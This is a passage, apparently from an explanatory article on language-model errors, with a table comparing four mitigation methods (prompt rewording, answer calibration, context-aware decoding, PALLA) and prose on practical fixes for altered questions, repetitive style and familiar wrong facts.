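| Method | What it requires | Extra cost | Errors it may reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Only the prompt | One rewrite per question | Trouble with rare words or complicated sentences |
| Correcting fixed answers | The probability of each answer | One extra run per prompt or option | A preference for common labels or phrases |
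| Context-aware decoding | Probabilities at every token, and a separate text to compare | About twice the computation | Answering from memory despite the supplied text |
| PALLA | Control over how the model writes, and an automatic checker | From about a quarter more tokens to ten times as many | Recurring mistakes that the checker can detect |

Users of a commercial chatbot can usually change only the prompt and settings. For altered questions, there is better evidence for using a reasoning mode than for rewording the question in common words, although reasoning helped some models much more than others. For repetitive style, a one-line instruction to avoid "not X but Y" reduced the construction in Boggia's tests. Developers with an open model can also train an adapter to reduce repetitive style.

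A familiar wrong fact is harder to fix, because the user may not notice it and no program can check it automatically. Methods that correct probabilities help only if the right answer is among the model's options or in a supplied text. Adding reliable information to the prompt is simpler and also works with closed models, as Hu and colleagues found with their questions about scientists. But someone has to find that information first. A method that makes a model rely more on a text can also lead it away from an answer it already had right, as in the question about Dumbledore.
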